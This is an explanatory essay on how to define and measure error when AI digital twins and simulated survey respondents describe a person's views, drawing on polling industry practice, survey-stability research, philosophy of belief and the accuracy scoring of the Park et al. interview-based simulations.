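# How to define and measure error when an AI describes a person's views

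## What AI systems do when they describe a person's views

A growing number of AI systems produce statements about what a particular person thinks, prefers or would say. Pollsters use them to estimate how a panel member would answer a question she has not been asked, and companies use them to test products on simulated customers. These statements can be wrong, but it is hard to define what counts as an error and even harder to measure it.

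Nearly all of these systems run on language models. A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and by picking one word after another it can write a letter, a summary or a reply to a questionnaire. The training text contains a great deal of human opinion, from newspaper columns to forum arguments, so a user can also instruct the model to answer as somebody else would.

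How well a model answers as someone else depends partly on what the user tells it about that person. A demographic persona is a simulated respondent that a researcher builds only from traits such as age, sex, income and party, and it does not represent any real individual. The researcher writes the traits into the prompt (the text that the model receives), adds a survey question and asks how a person of that type would reply. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and is told to answer as that person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that researchers can combine digital twins into any segment of the population, but cannot split a demographic persona into individuals.

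Twins are built from varying amounts and kinds of data. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one research team that had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, then put the transcripts, about 6,500 words per person, directly into the prompt. They describe another that asked 2,058 people more than 500 survey questions each. Kinzinger and Hartmann used existing data from a German panel study, with over 900 questions and answers per respondent for 2023 alone. Even so, they call every twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

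What comes out of the model is often less definite than an opinion. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave language models eight of a real respondent's earlier survey answers, in some conditions with fifteen demographic traits as well, and then a further question whose answer they held back. For each permitted reply $k$ they computed a likelihood $L_k$, the probability that the model would write exactly those words, and divided it by the total for all the permitted replies:

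$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Suppose a model assigns likelihoods of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.02 to a question's five replies, which run from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Dividing each by their total, 0.20, gives shares of 5%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 10%. Someone still has to turn those shares into a statement about the person. One option is "supports it", but that leaves out the 40% the model put on the three replies that don't express support.

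### Four tasks

Describing a person's views can mean several different jobs, and an output that would do for one of them may be useless for another.

AI systems most commonly predict how a person would answer a question. Gallup, the American polling organisation, is testing this with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have sat for in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. The two organisations build an AI agent from each member's interview and survey responses, then prompt it to predict how people might respond to a new question. The prediction is an answer the panel member could have chosen, so it can be compared with the member's own answer.

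Writing in someone's voice is different from stating their views accurately. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that imitate humans, cites an email product advertised as matching "the voice and tone in the emails you've already sent". A draft from such a product can sound exactly like the sender but commit her to a position she rejects, or it can state her position correctly in words she would never use.

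A third job is summarising a person's position or placing it on a scale, as in "she is sceptical of the new tax" or "he is on the centre-left". The system has to compress many things the person said into one, and it can mislead by what it leaves out. Summaries are already used to build digital twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann built some of their twins from a narrative summary of each person and others from the raw record of questions and answers. When they used all the information they had, the raw record gave more accurate predictions with all three models they tried. This suggests, but does not prove, that the summaries lost something about the individual.

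Finally, an AI system can act as an AI representative, an agent that argues, ranks or votes on a particular person's behalf. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a research system from 2024, does a limited version of this. Participants write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model estimates how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that participant wrote. A simulated election then uses the estimated rankings to pick the draft that goes back to the group. A mistake in one participant's estimated ranking may or may not change which statement wins, depending on the other participants' rankings.

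### How widely people use these systems

Researchers commonly survey simulated respondents in place of people, a practice called silicon sampling. It accounted for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys in a 2025 review that *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) assembles 77 papers since January 2023 on language models as stand-ins for human participants, and classes 61 as supporting this use and 16 as critical of it. The 77 papers are a selection rather than a full count, so the true number is probably higher.

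Polling organisations are divided over the use of simulated responses. Ipsos is building panels of digital twins with a Stanford laboratory, and YouGov sells access to twins of its own panel members. Gallup says it will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates. Pew Research Center built twins of its panelists as an experiment. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concluded that these twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew interviews only real people for the polls it publishes.

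News reports have included simulated opinion, and readers have not always known it. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, using a figure from Aaru, a company that polls simulated people. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that Axios had to add a note disclosing this. At about the same time, according to Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 real respondents. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne leaves such polls out. Political campaigns can also use simulated people. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers who study focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

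The commercial market is in consumer research. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and that the consultancy Deloitte is also a client. Simile puts the accuracy of its twins at 85 to 99%, but a customer can learn very little from that figure without knowing what counted as a correct answer.

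### Ground truth

Sometimes there is ground truth, an independent record that settles whether an output is correct. Elections provide one. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with the results of 14 Senate races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 percentage points, while same-day averages of ordinary polls missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight than small ones.) Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but this matters less because anyone who doubts the comparison can look up the votes.

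No official result will ever establish whether a particular voter favours rent control. The evidence about her view includes what she ticked on a survey, what she told a friend, what she signed and what she says if asked again, and these may conflict.

YouGov describes the absence of "verifiable ground truth" as the core limitation of rival products. It lets clients put the same questions to live people, including the panel members whose AI twins they have just consulted. This shows whether a twin gave the answer that its human counterpart then gave, which is all a client needs if they only want to predict answers. If they want to know what the panel members think, the live answers are good additional evidence, but they don't settle the question because they are still survey answers.

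In many applications nobody collects even that. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe how researchers commonly check a model against human data in one setting and then rely on it in a related setting where they have none. Some propose to use it for people who are hard to reach, or for past attitudes. Accuracy in the first setting may not carry over to the second. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared a system of digital twins with real polls. The system came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

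### Why an answer is not the view itself

Most people who take part in a survey try to answer honestly, so their answers depend largely on what they think. But other things also affect answers, and some answers have nothing to do with the respondent's views. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who directs the centre's survey methods, describes "bogus respondents" who rush through questionnaires for the payment and tend to choose positive replies such as "yes" or "approve". Even if an AI system predicted those replies perfectly, its predictions would give no information about anyone's opinions.

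Even sincere answers can be an imperfect record of a person's views. Respondents can't express "yes, but only for large landlords" on a five-point scale, and Gallup conducts its long interviews because closed questions alone cannot fully capture people's attitudes. People also don't always answer the same question the same way, so researchers who build twins often repeat their questions to the same participants after two weeks. Some of the changes are slips, some are changes of mind, and others may occur because the person had no settled view. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists contradictory responses and "weakly structured attitudes" among the features of real respondents that a faithful simulation would have to reproduce.

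A person's survey answers may also differ from their conduct, since ticking a box in favour of a policy requires no sacrifice, while voting or paying for it does. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that a simulated sample's agreement with human survey responses cannot show that the sample predicts what people will do. The same applies to a description of a single person. However, conduct is not necessarily a better guide to a person's real view than a survey answer, because people also sign things to please their neighbours.

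### Maria and the rent cap

Maria is a hypothetical voter whose city is considering a cap on rents. A pollster asks her whether the city should adopt it, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and she answers 4. Asked again two weeks later, she answers 3, the midpoint. She then signs a public letter in favour of the cap, reads a briefing on the policy, and answers 2 when the pollster asks a third time. When someone then asks an AI system where Maria stands, it replies that she "supports rent control".

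Whether the sentence is an error depends on which evidence it is compared with. Maria's first answer and her signature fit it, her neutral second answer does not, and her latest answer contradicts it. Averaging her answers does not help. The mean of 4, 3 and 2 is 3, which makes her neutral even though she gave a neutral answer only once, and averaging treats whatever she learned from the briefing as noise. The sentence also omits the date and strength of her view, and it refers to rent control in general when all the evidence concerns one cap in one city. Maria might favour this cap and oppose most others.

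The error depends largely on the target the description has to match, which could be a recorded answer, a disposition, a considered view or a public position. But even people who agree on the target may measure the error differently. They can compare the AI's output with Maria's answers, allowing for the fact that she does not always answer the same way. They can check whether the AI distinguished Maria from other people of her age, income and party, or would have produced the same sentence for any of them. They can ask Maria to judge the sentence, knowing that she might accept it on the day she signs the letter and reject it after the briefing. They can ask outside judges whether the description resembles Maria closely enough to pass for her own words. They can test the AI's consistency without involving Maria, for instance by rewording the question to see whether "supports" changes to "opposes".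 And if the AI is to vote on the cap in her place, they can ask whether the decision would have been different had Maria voted herself.

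## What a description of someone's view could be right or wrong about

A description of Maria's view could be right or wrong about any of at least five things. The easiest way to tell them apart is to check the same sentence, "Maria supports the rent cap", against each one.

### Five targets

A recorded answer is what Maria ticked in response to one wording on one occasion. If this is the target, a description is wrong when it differs from the record. Her state of mind doesn't matter, because a careless tick is still the answer she gave. "Maria supports the rent cap" is right about her first answer (4) and wrong about her second (3) and third (2). Researchers use this target when they test a digital twin by holding back one of the person's answers and checking whether the twin reproduces it.

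The second target is a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in a jar. Maria's disposition to answer is the pattern of replies she would give if the pollster could ask her about the cap in many wordings and on many occasions. Choose a set of wordings $W$ and a set of occasions $T$, and let $A_{w,t}$ be her reply to wording $w$ on occasion $t$. The share of her replies that would fall on option $k$ is

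$$D_k = \frac{1}{|W|\,|T|}\sum_{w \in W}\sum_{t \in T}\Pr(A_{w,t}=k)$$

Suppose the shares are 60% for support, 15% for neutral and 25% for opposition. "Maria supports the rent cap" is then right if it means she would usually say so, but wrong if it means she would say so every time. The shares also depend on what $W$ and $T$ include. Wordings that mention landlords' profits would probably raise her support, those that mention a shortage of new flats would probably lower it, and nobody has a neutral list of all possible wordings. In the example, Maria actually gave only three answers, all to the same wording, and the briefing may have changed the disposition itself before she gave the third.

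It can be unclear which of these two targets a language model's output describes. If a model puts 60% on "support", the figure may express uncertainty about the one answer Maria gave, or it may estimate how often she would answer "support". One recorded answer is very little evidence about whether an estimate of that frequency is accurate.

Maria's considered view is the answer she would give after learning the relevant facts and taking time to think. A description of it is wrong if it differs from that answer, which is hypothetical for most people on most questions. Maria answered 2 after reading a briefing, which is some evidence that "supports" is wrong under this target. But briefings from a tenants' union and a landlords' association could have moved her in opposite directions, so someone has to specify the conditions, and even fair briefings may not all lead her to the same answer.

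A person's public position is what she has said or signed in her own name where others could see it. "Maria supports the rent cap" is right as a description of her public position, because she signed the letter and has not withdrawn her name. It would be right even if she had signed only to please a neighbour. A public position is therefore a poor guide to private opinion, but it is all a newspaper needs to list the letter's signatories.

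Finally, a description can aim at what a good interpreter would ascribe to Maria if they knew everything she had said and done, and in what order, and tried to make the best overall sense of it. Under this target, a description is wrong if the evidence as a whole clearly favours a different one. Maria signed the letter before she read the briefing and ticked 2 afterwards, so an interpreter would probably say that she backed the cap at first and then turned against it, or at least became less supportive. "Maria supports the rent cap" would have been a reasonable description on the day she signed, but it is a bad one now.

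A company can therefore be right to count the sentence as correct because Maria signed the letter, even if Maria is also right when she complains that she no longer holds that view.

### The argument that there is nothing to be wrong about

A sceptic can accept that there are ticks and letters but deny that there is any view behind them for an AI system to misdescribe. The argument runs as follows:

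1. A description of someone's view can be in error only if there is a fact about what that view is.
2. On many questions, people's answers shift with the wording, the order of the questions and the day.
3. Where a person's answers shift in this way, there is no fact about what her view is.
4. So on many questions, a description of a person's view cannot be in error.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one premise. The second premise has the most evidence.

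Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answer should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a "hard core" of respondents held fixed opinions and that nearly everyone else was answering at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

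His model has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to check a description of one person. If a share $s$ of respondents hold fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Thirteen in twenty is 0.65, which gives $s = 0.30$. The other 0.35 are coin-flippers who happened to repeat themselves. So more than half of the people whose answers look consistent (0.35 out of 0.65, or 54%) would have no opinion on the question for a digital twin to get right, even if it matched both of their answers. This is only an illustration, because the model fitted almost perfectly on just one question. That question, which Converse had picked as the most likely to fit, was about the role of government and private business in housing and electric power. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people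 who had really changed their minds.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, accept that answers are unstable but think Converse misread the cause. They argue that the typical respondent has several conflicting opinions on an issue, and they explain the instability with three assumptions. First, most people hold opposing "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, on most issues. Second, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Third, considerations they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

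Suppose Maria has six considerations in favour of the cap and four against, all equally likely to occur to her. If only one comes to mind when the pollster rings, she will favour the cap six times in ten. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she will favour it two times in three. A briefing that makes the opposing considerations easier to recall could turn her against the cap even if all ten stay the same.

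Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who behaved much like this. In May the teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. They also cite a Cold War experiment on question order. When interviewers began by asking Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, 37% said yes. That rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. It's hard to say which figure is the public's view, or what a person thought if she would have said no in the first version and yes in the second.

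A respondent might give inconsistent answers about foreign policy because she has never thought about it. Research on constructed preferences finds similar reversals even when people face simple options with all the odds stated. *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Participants chose each bet about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

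If a gambler chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected, it is unclear which she prefers, because neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the correct way to measure preference. The same thing happens with public policy. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

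Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than looking up one they already had. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding of preference reversals, but reproduced it. Other researchers later eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. So people can learn to have consistent preferences about bets. This is little help with the rent cap, because Maria faces no penalty for telling a pollster one thing in March and another in April.

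### Whether the opinions or the questions are unstable

An unstable answer may be a poor measurement of a stable opinion. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, applied this idea to the earlier evidence and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Someone who wants a cap only for large landlords, for instance, may tick 4 one day and 3 the next without having changed her mind. A simple version of the idea treats each answer $y_t$ as a fixed attitude $x$ plus an error $e_t$ that varies between occasions. If the errors are random, the correlation between people's answers on two occasions is

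$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the attitudes do, $r$ is only 0.5 although every attitude has stayed exactly where it was.

Averaging answers to several questions on one subject should partly cancel out random errors. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues* and found stable opinions throughout the public, at least on broad areas of policy. *Static stability and evolving constraint* reports a similar result from American panel surveys of the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

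Even a steady average of Maria's answers to economic questions is weak evidence of her view on the rent cap, because she could lean left on economics and still depart from her usual position on this issue. Freeder, Lenz and Turney argue in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that averaging reduces random variation from any source, so a steadier average doesn't show that vague questions made the individual answers unstable. They averaged the same Americans' answers to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The two averages correlated at 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on all four issues, and at 0.36 among people who knew this for none. If vague questions had been the main problem, averaging should have made both groups' scores stable. The researchers estimate that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views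 on many policy issues.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, treat the dispute as a question of how much. They model person $i$'s underlying response to question $j$ in interview $t$ as

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

A person's answer to a policy question can be divided into three parts: what her general ideology predicts, her lasting departure from that prediction, and whatever differs between interviews. An analysis of 13 policy questions that Americans answered twice in early 2014 attributes 14% of the variation to ideology, 42% to lasting individual departures and 45% to instability. Some of the instability may be real changes of mind, which two interviews are not enough to separate from noise. More than half of the variation is still stable, and an AI system can be wrong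 about it. Most of this stable part is specific to the individual, so a system that knows only a person's ideology will miss it.

The second premise is therefore true of many people on many questions, but the extent varies a great deal. Lauderdale and colleagues found fairly stable answers on immigration and very unstable ones on trade unions. We can't tell from the premise alone whether Maria has a settled view of the rent cap.

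Designers of simulated respondents have to take a side in this dispute. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that demographic personas match their party's positions too closely. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in real people's. Common remedies, such as making the model's choice of words more random, weaken this match mainly by making the personas answer at random, something like Converse's coin-flippers. With the Qwen model, the personas' answers were then only 33 to 59% as reliable on repetition as those of real people over ten days. Bang and colleagues instead gave personas lasting departures from their party's position, and gave more of them to personas with little interest in politics. In the equation above, this amounts to adding to $\nu$ without changing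 $\varepsilon$. Their human data partly support this choice, since weaker partisans answered no less consistently than strong ones.

### What it takes to have a view

Suppose Maria's answers really are unstable and better questions would not steady them. The third premise is that there is then no fact about her view. Whether that is true depends on what a view is.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. On the first, whether a person has a certain belief is like whether she has caught a certain virus. There is a fact inside her, and observers can guess it well or badly. On the second, it is more like whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on interpretation. The third premise is weak on the virus view, because an unreliable test can come back positive on Monday and negative on Tuesday while the patient is infected throughout. Similarly,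 unstable answers would show that surveys are a bad test for opinions, but the person might still have the opinion.

The premise looks more plausible if a belief is just a set of tendencies. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) defends the view that to believe something is to be disposed to do and experience certain things. In *A dispositional approach to attitudes* (2013), he extends this view to other attitudes, such as approving of a president's foreign policy. He argues that a person has an attitude mainly to the extent that her dispositions match its stereotype, the pattern ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. The stereotype for supporting a rent cap would include telling pollsters you support it, but also voting for it, feeling pleased when the council passes it and arguing with friends who call it harmful.

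Maria could match only part of the stereotype. Schwitzgebel calls this an "in-between" case, in which it is not quite right to say either that she supports the cap or that she doesn't. But the facts about her dispositions still rule out many descriptions of her view. For example, "Maria would back the cap whatever she read about it" is wrong even if "Maria supports the cap" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

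Moore and Botterill (2023) reject this account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They discuss a rival view, representationalism, which holds that a belief is something represented in the mind, and they dispute that it explains in-between cases any less well than the dispositional account. Their objection does not support the third premise, because if Maria's support for the cap is a representation in her mind, whether she has it is still a fact about her, however erratically she answers surveys.

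Interpretive accounts allow for more indeterminacy. Dennett proposes treating a person as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and predicting what she will do. If such predictions reliably succeed, she has those beliefs, and no hidden fact about her could show otherwise. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs to patterns in noisy data. One observer may see a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and their predictions may be about equally good. "Maria supports the cap but wavers" and "Maria supported the cap until she read about it" could be two such patterns. "Maria has opposed the cap from the start" is ruled out because it fits neither her first answer nor her signature.

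The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who at first knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what she believes, and has to work out both together. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is largely coherent and rational, a requirement that *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces through Davidson's work on belief. Even then, no objective test can decide between some rival interpretations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The two scales give different numbers for the same temperature and both are correct, but a thermometer marked in either scale can still be wrong.

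The comparison with temperature scales may be too generous, since an exact formula converts Fahrenheit to Celsius and none converts one reading of Maria into another. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people ascribe beliefs by many different standards, so what someone believes is partly indeterminate between interpreters. A canvasser deciding whether to knock on Maria's door might reasonably describe her differently from a friend deciding whether to raise the subject at dinner. The target "what a good interpreter would ascribe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the interpretation is for.

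The first premise also has a problem. Even if there is no fact about whether Maria supports the cap, an AI system that reports that she does has told its user something untrue, much as a commentator would by naming the winner of a drawn match. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a statement false or neither true nor false, but the user is worse informed either way. The system could have avoided the mistake by reporting that Maria gives different answers at different times. Zaller and Feldman conclude that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance", and a description can get either wrong.

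So the argument only partly supports its conclusion. When a person's view is unsettled, several descriptions of it may be equally acceptable, and some disputes about it will have no answer. But a description is still wrong if it contradicts the whole pattern or presents an unsettled view as firm.

### How far the person is the authority

If Maria reads "Maria supports the rent cap" and replies that she doesn't, most people will take her word for it. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority. She has it partly because she has evidence nobody else has, including thoughts she never voiced. She can also settle the question by answering it. If she has been wavering and now declares against the cap, she has taken a position she may not have held a minute earlier.

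Her authority has limits. In a well-known paper of 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. This is evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something. It is not evidence that they are wrong about what they chose. If Maria says that she opposes the cap because of the briefing, she could be mistaken about the briefing's influence and right that she opposes the cap. (Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, raise doubts about the second kind of knowledge too.)

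People can also sincerely state an opinion and fail to act on it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though they were not. He treats this as another in-between case. What these people say is good evidence of what they judge when they consider the question, but much weaker evidence of how they will treat a job applicant.

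Asking Maria to think harder before she answers may not help. Zaller and Feldman expected that people who talked through an issue first would give steadier answers a month later. The answers were no steadier, and those of less politically aware respondents seemed to become less steady. The comparison was flawed, because only people who answered without this preparation were explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less aware took it. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Wilson and others in which giving reasons made people's reports of their attitudes less reliable as predictors, possibly because reasons are easier to put into words than feelings. Reflection may therefore produce a new opinion rather than a more accurate report of the old one.

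How much weight Maria's word should carry depends on what is being described. She has no special authority over her recorded answers, since she may misremember what she ticked and the pollster has her answers on file. Similarly, the text of the letter settles what she said in public, although she can withdraw her name from it. Her account of her own dispositions is important evidence, but her behaviour can be evidence against it. She may be no better than anyone else at predicting what she would think after reading a new briefing. A good interpreter would give her denial a lot of weight and overrule it only for a strong reason.

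### What an error claim has to specify

"The AI got Maria wrong" is too vague to check. A checkable claim names the target, the occasion and the level of detail. For example, anyone with the pollster's file can confirm that "the description gives the wrong direction for the answer Maria ticked after reading the briefing." "The description misstates her public position" can also be checked, and it is false because the letter she signed takes the position described.

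A description can be right at one level of detail and wrong at another. If a digital twin predicts 5 and Maria ticks 4, it has the wrong point on the scale but the right side of the issue. People also seem to be more consistent about which side they take than about which point they choose. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the response options into three (move policy one way, keep it as it is, move it the other way), the share of variation they attributed to ideology rose from 14% to 20%, and all of the increase came out of the share they had attributed to instability. There may be a fact about which way Maria wants rent policy to move even if there is none about whether she is a 4 or a 5.

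Detail includes both the scope of the policy and the strength of the opinion. "Maria supports rent control" would overstate what anyone knows about her even if she had ticked 5 all three times.

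## Scoring against the person's own answers

The best-known accuracy figures for digital twins come from tests in which researchers withhold some of a person's recorded answers and check whether the twin can predict them.

### The held-out answer method

Suppose a company wants to test a digital twin of Maria. It interviews her, has her fill in a long questionnaire, and sets some of her answers aside, including the 4 she gave on the rent cap. The language model receives everything else and predicts the missing answers. If $a_i$ is Maria's answer to hidden question $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the prediction and there are $n$ hidden questions, the twin's accuracy is

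$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Two weeks later the company asks Maria the same questions again. The share of answers she repeats is her retest agreement, which gives a rough idea of how predictable she is. On the rent cap she fails to match herself, because this time she ticks 3.

Under this measure, predictions of 5 and 1 are equally wrong, although 5 is much closer to Maria's 4. For answers on a scale, researchers can instead report the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports this error for digital twins of crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. On a seven-point scale, the twins were off by 0.97 points on average. That figure covers only the questions on which the model was more than 75% confident,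 about half of the total. The system passed the rest to the workers.

An average error of 0.97 is hard to interpret on its own. If nearly everyone ticks 5 or 6, a twin that always predicts 5 will have a lower error without using any information about the person. A useful score therefore compares the twin's error with how closely people match their own earlier answers and with the error of a system that has no information about them.

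### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) allows both comparisons. This Stanford-led study put two-hour interview transcripts directly into the prompt, first using the language model GPT-4o. The team has since rebuilt the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and revised the paper.

A survey firm recruited the participants online in 2024. An AI interviewer asked each participant questions from a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered life history, work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for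 real money. About two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, but not the interview.

An interview can directly reveal the answer to a survey question. For example, both the interviewer and the General Social Survey ask participants whether they were born in the United States. Park and colleagues therefore checked every survey question against every interview question, a total of 54,694 pairs. A language model flagged near-duplicates, people reviewed its judgements, and the team dropped 27 survey questions. One asked for the participant's star sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth the interviewer had asked for. Keeping those questions would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based simulations from 69.4% to 72.4%.

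On the remaining 150 questions, the model matched 60.4% of participants' answers when it was given only their age, gender, race, party and ideology. It matched 69.4% when given the interview transcript instead, and 72.8% when given both the transcript and the participant's other survey answers. Participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers. The modal-answer baseline, which gives everyone the most common answer to each question, would have matched 59.3%. When given a short self-description that participants wrote for the study, the model matched 59.7%, barely more than the baseline.

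The model kept most of its gain from the interviews when the team shortened them. Bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, and transcripts with a random 80% of the exchanges removed gave 67.1%.

The highest score, 75.2%, came from fine-tuning a smaller model, which means training it further, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Before fine-tuning, that model scored 69.0% on the same information. A conventional statistical classifier trained on other participants' answers scored 72.6% without a language model, about the same as the best simulation that used only a prompt. Fine-tuning and the classifier both require several hundred people to have already answered the question, so neither helps a client whose question is new.

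Newer language models have gradually improved the results. In a test on 50 participants, using interviews alone, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by five percentage points, to about 70%. The participants themselves repeated 80% of their own answers.

These averages mix views with facts. Of the 150 questions, 35 concern facts and behaviour, such as whether the participant has a supervisor at work, and another 18 are self-descriptions, such as how healthy the participant feels. The simulations that used both interviews and surveys matched 81% of answers about facts and behaviour, four points short of participants' own consistency. They matched 71% of answers about political attitudes and votes, seven points short, and 69% of answers about social and moral attitudes, ten points short. The overall figure of 72.8% therefore somewhat overstates how well the simulations predicted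 opinions.

Park and two of his co-authors later founded Simile, which sells digital twins, so they have a financial interest in the method. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Personality and games for money

The personality questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The simulations based on demographics were off by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everyone the sample's average score. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the error to 0.47. Participants' own scores changed by 0.30 points over two weeks.

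Park and colleagues also report correlations, which make the same predictions look better. The correlation was 0.73 for simulations built from demographics, 0.83 for those built from interviews and 0.86 for those built from interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 for participants' own retest. These figures measure how well a simulation ranks one person's five traits. A model can score fairly well by predicting a typical profile, since many people are more agreeable than neurotic. When the team instead measured how well the interview-based simulations ranked different people on each trait, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.56.

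The extra information didn't help predict how participants played the games, such as one in which they decide how to split $5 with a stranger. With every game rescaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average for each game gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. None of the transcripts mentioned how the person would play, and the model rarely found anything in them that it could use to infer this.

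Fine-tuned models had lower errors on the games, but not because they distinguished between individuals. One model, given only demographics, predicted the same answer for every participant in each game, and its error was only 0.25. This is possible because the single guess that minimises average absolute error is the median. If most people give away half of their $5 and a few give nothing, always predicting half produces a smaller average error than always predicting the mean.

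### How the choice of score changes the impression

The 2024 version of the study became known for a different number. The interview-based simulations had matched 68.85% of answers, and participants had repeated 81.25% of theirs. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second for each participant and averaged the results, which gave 85%. This ratio is called normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{A}{R}$$

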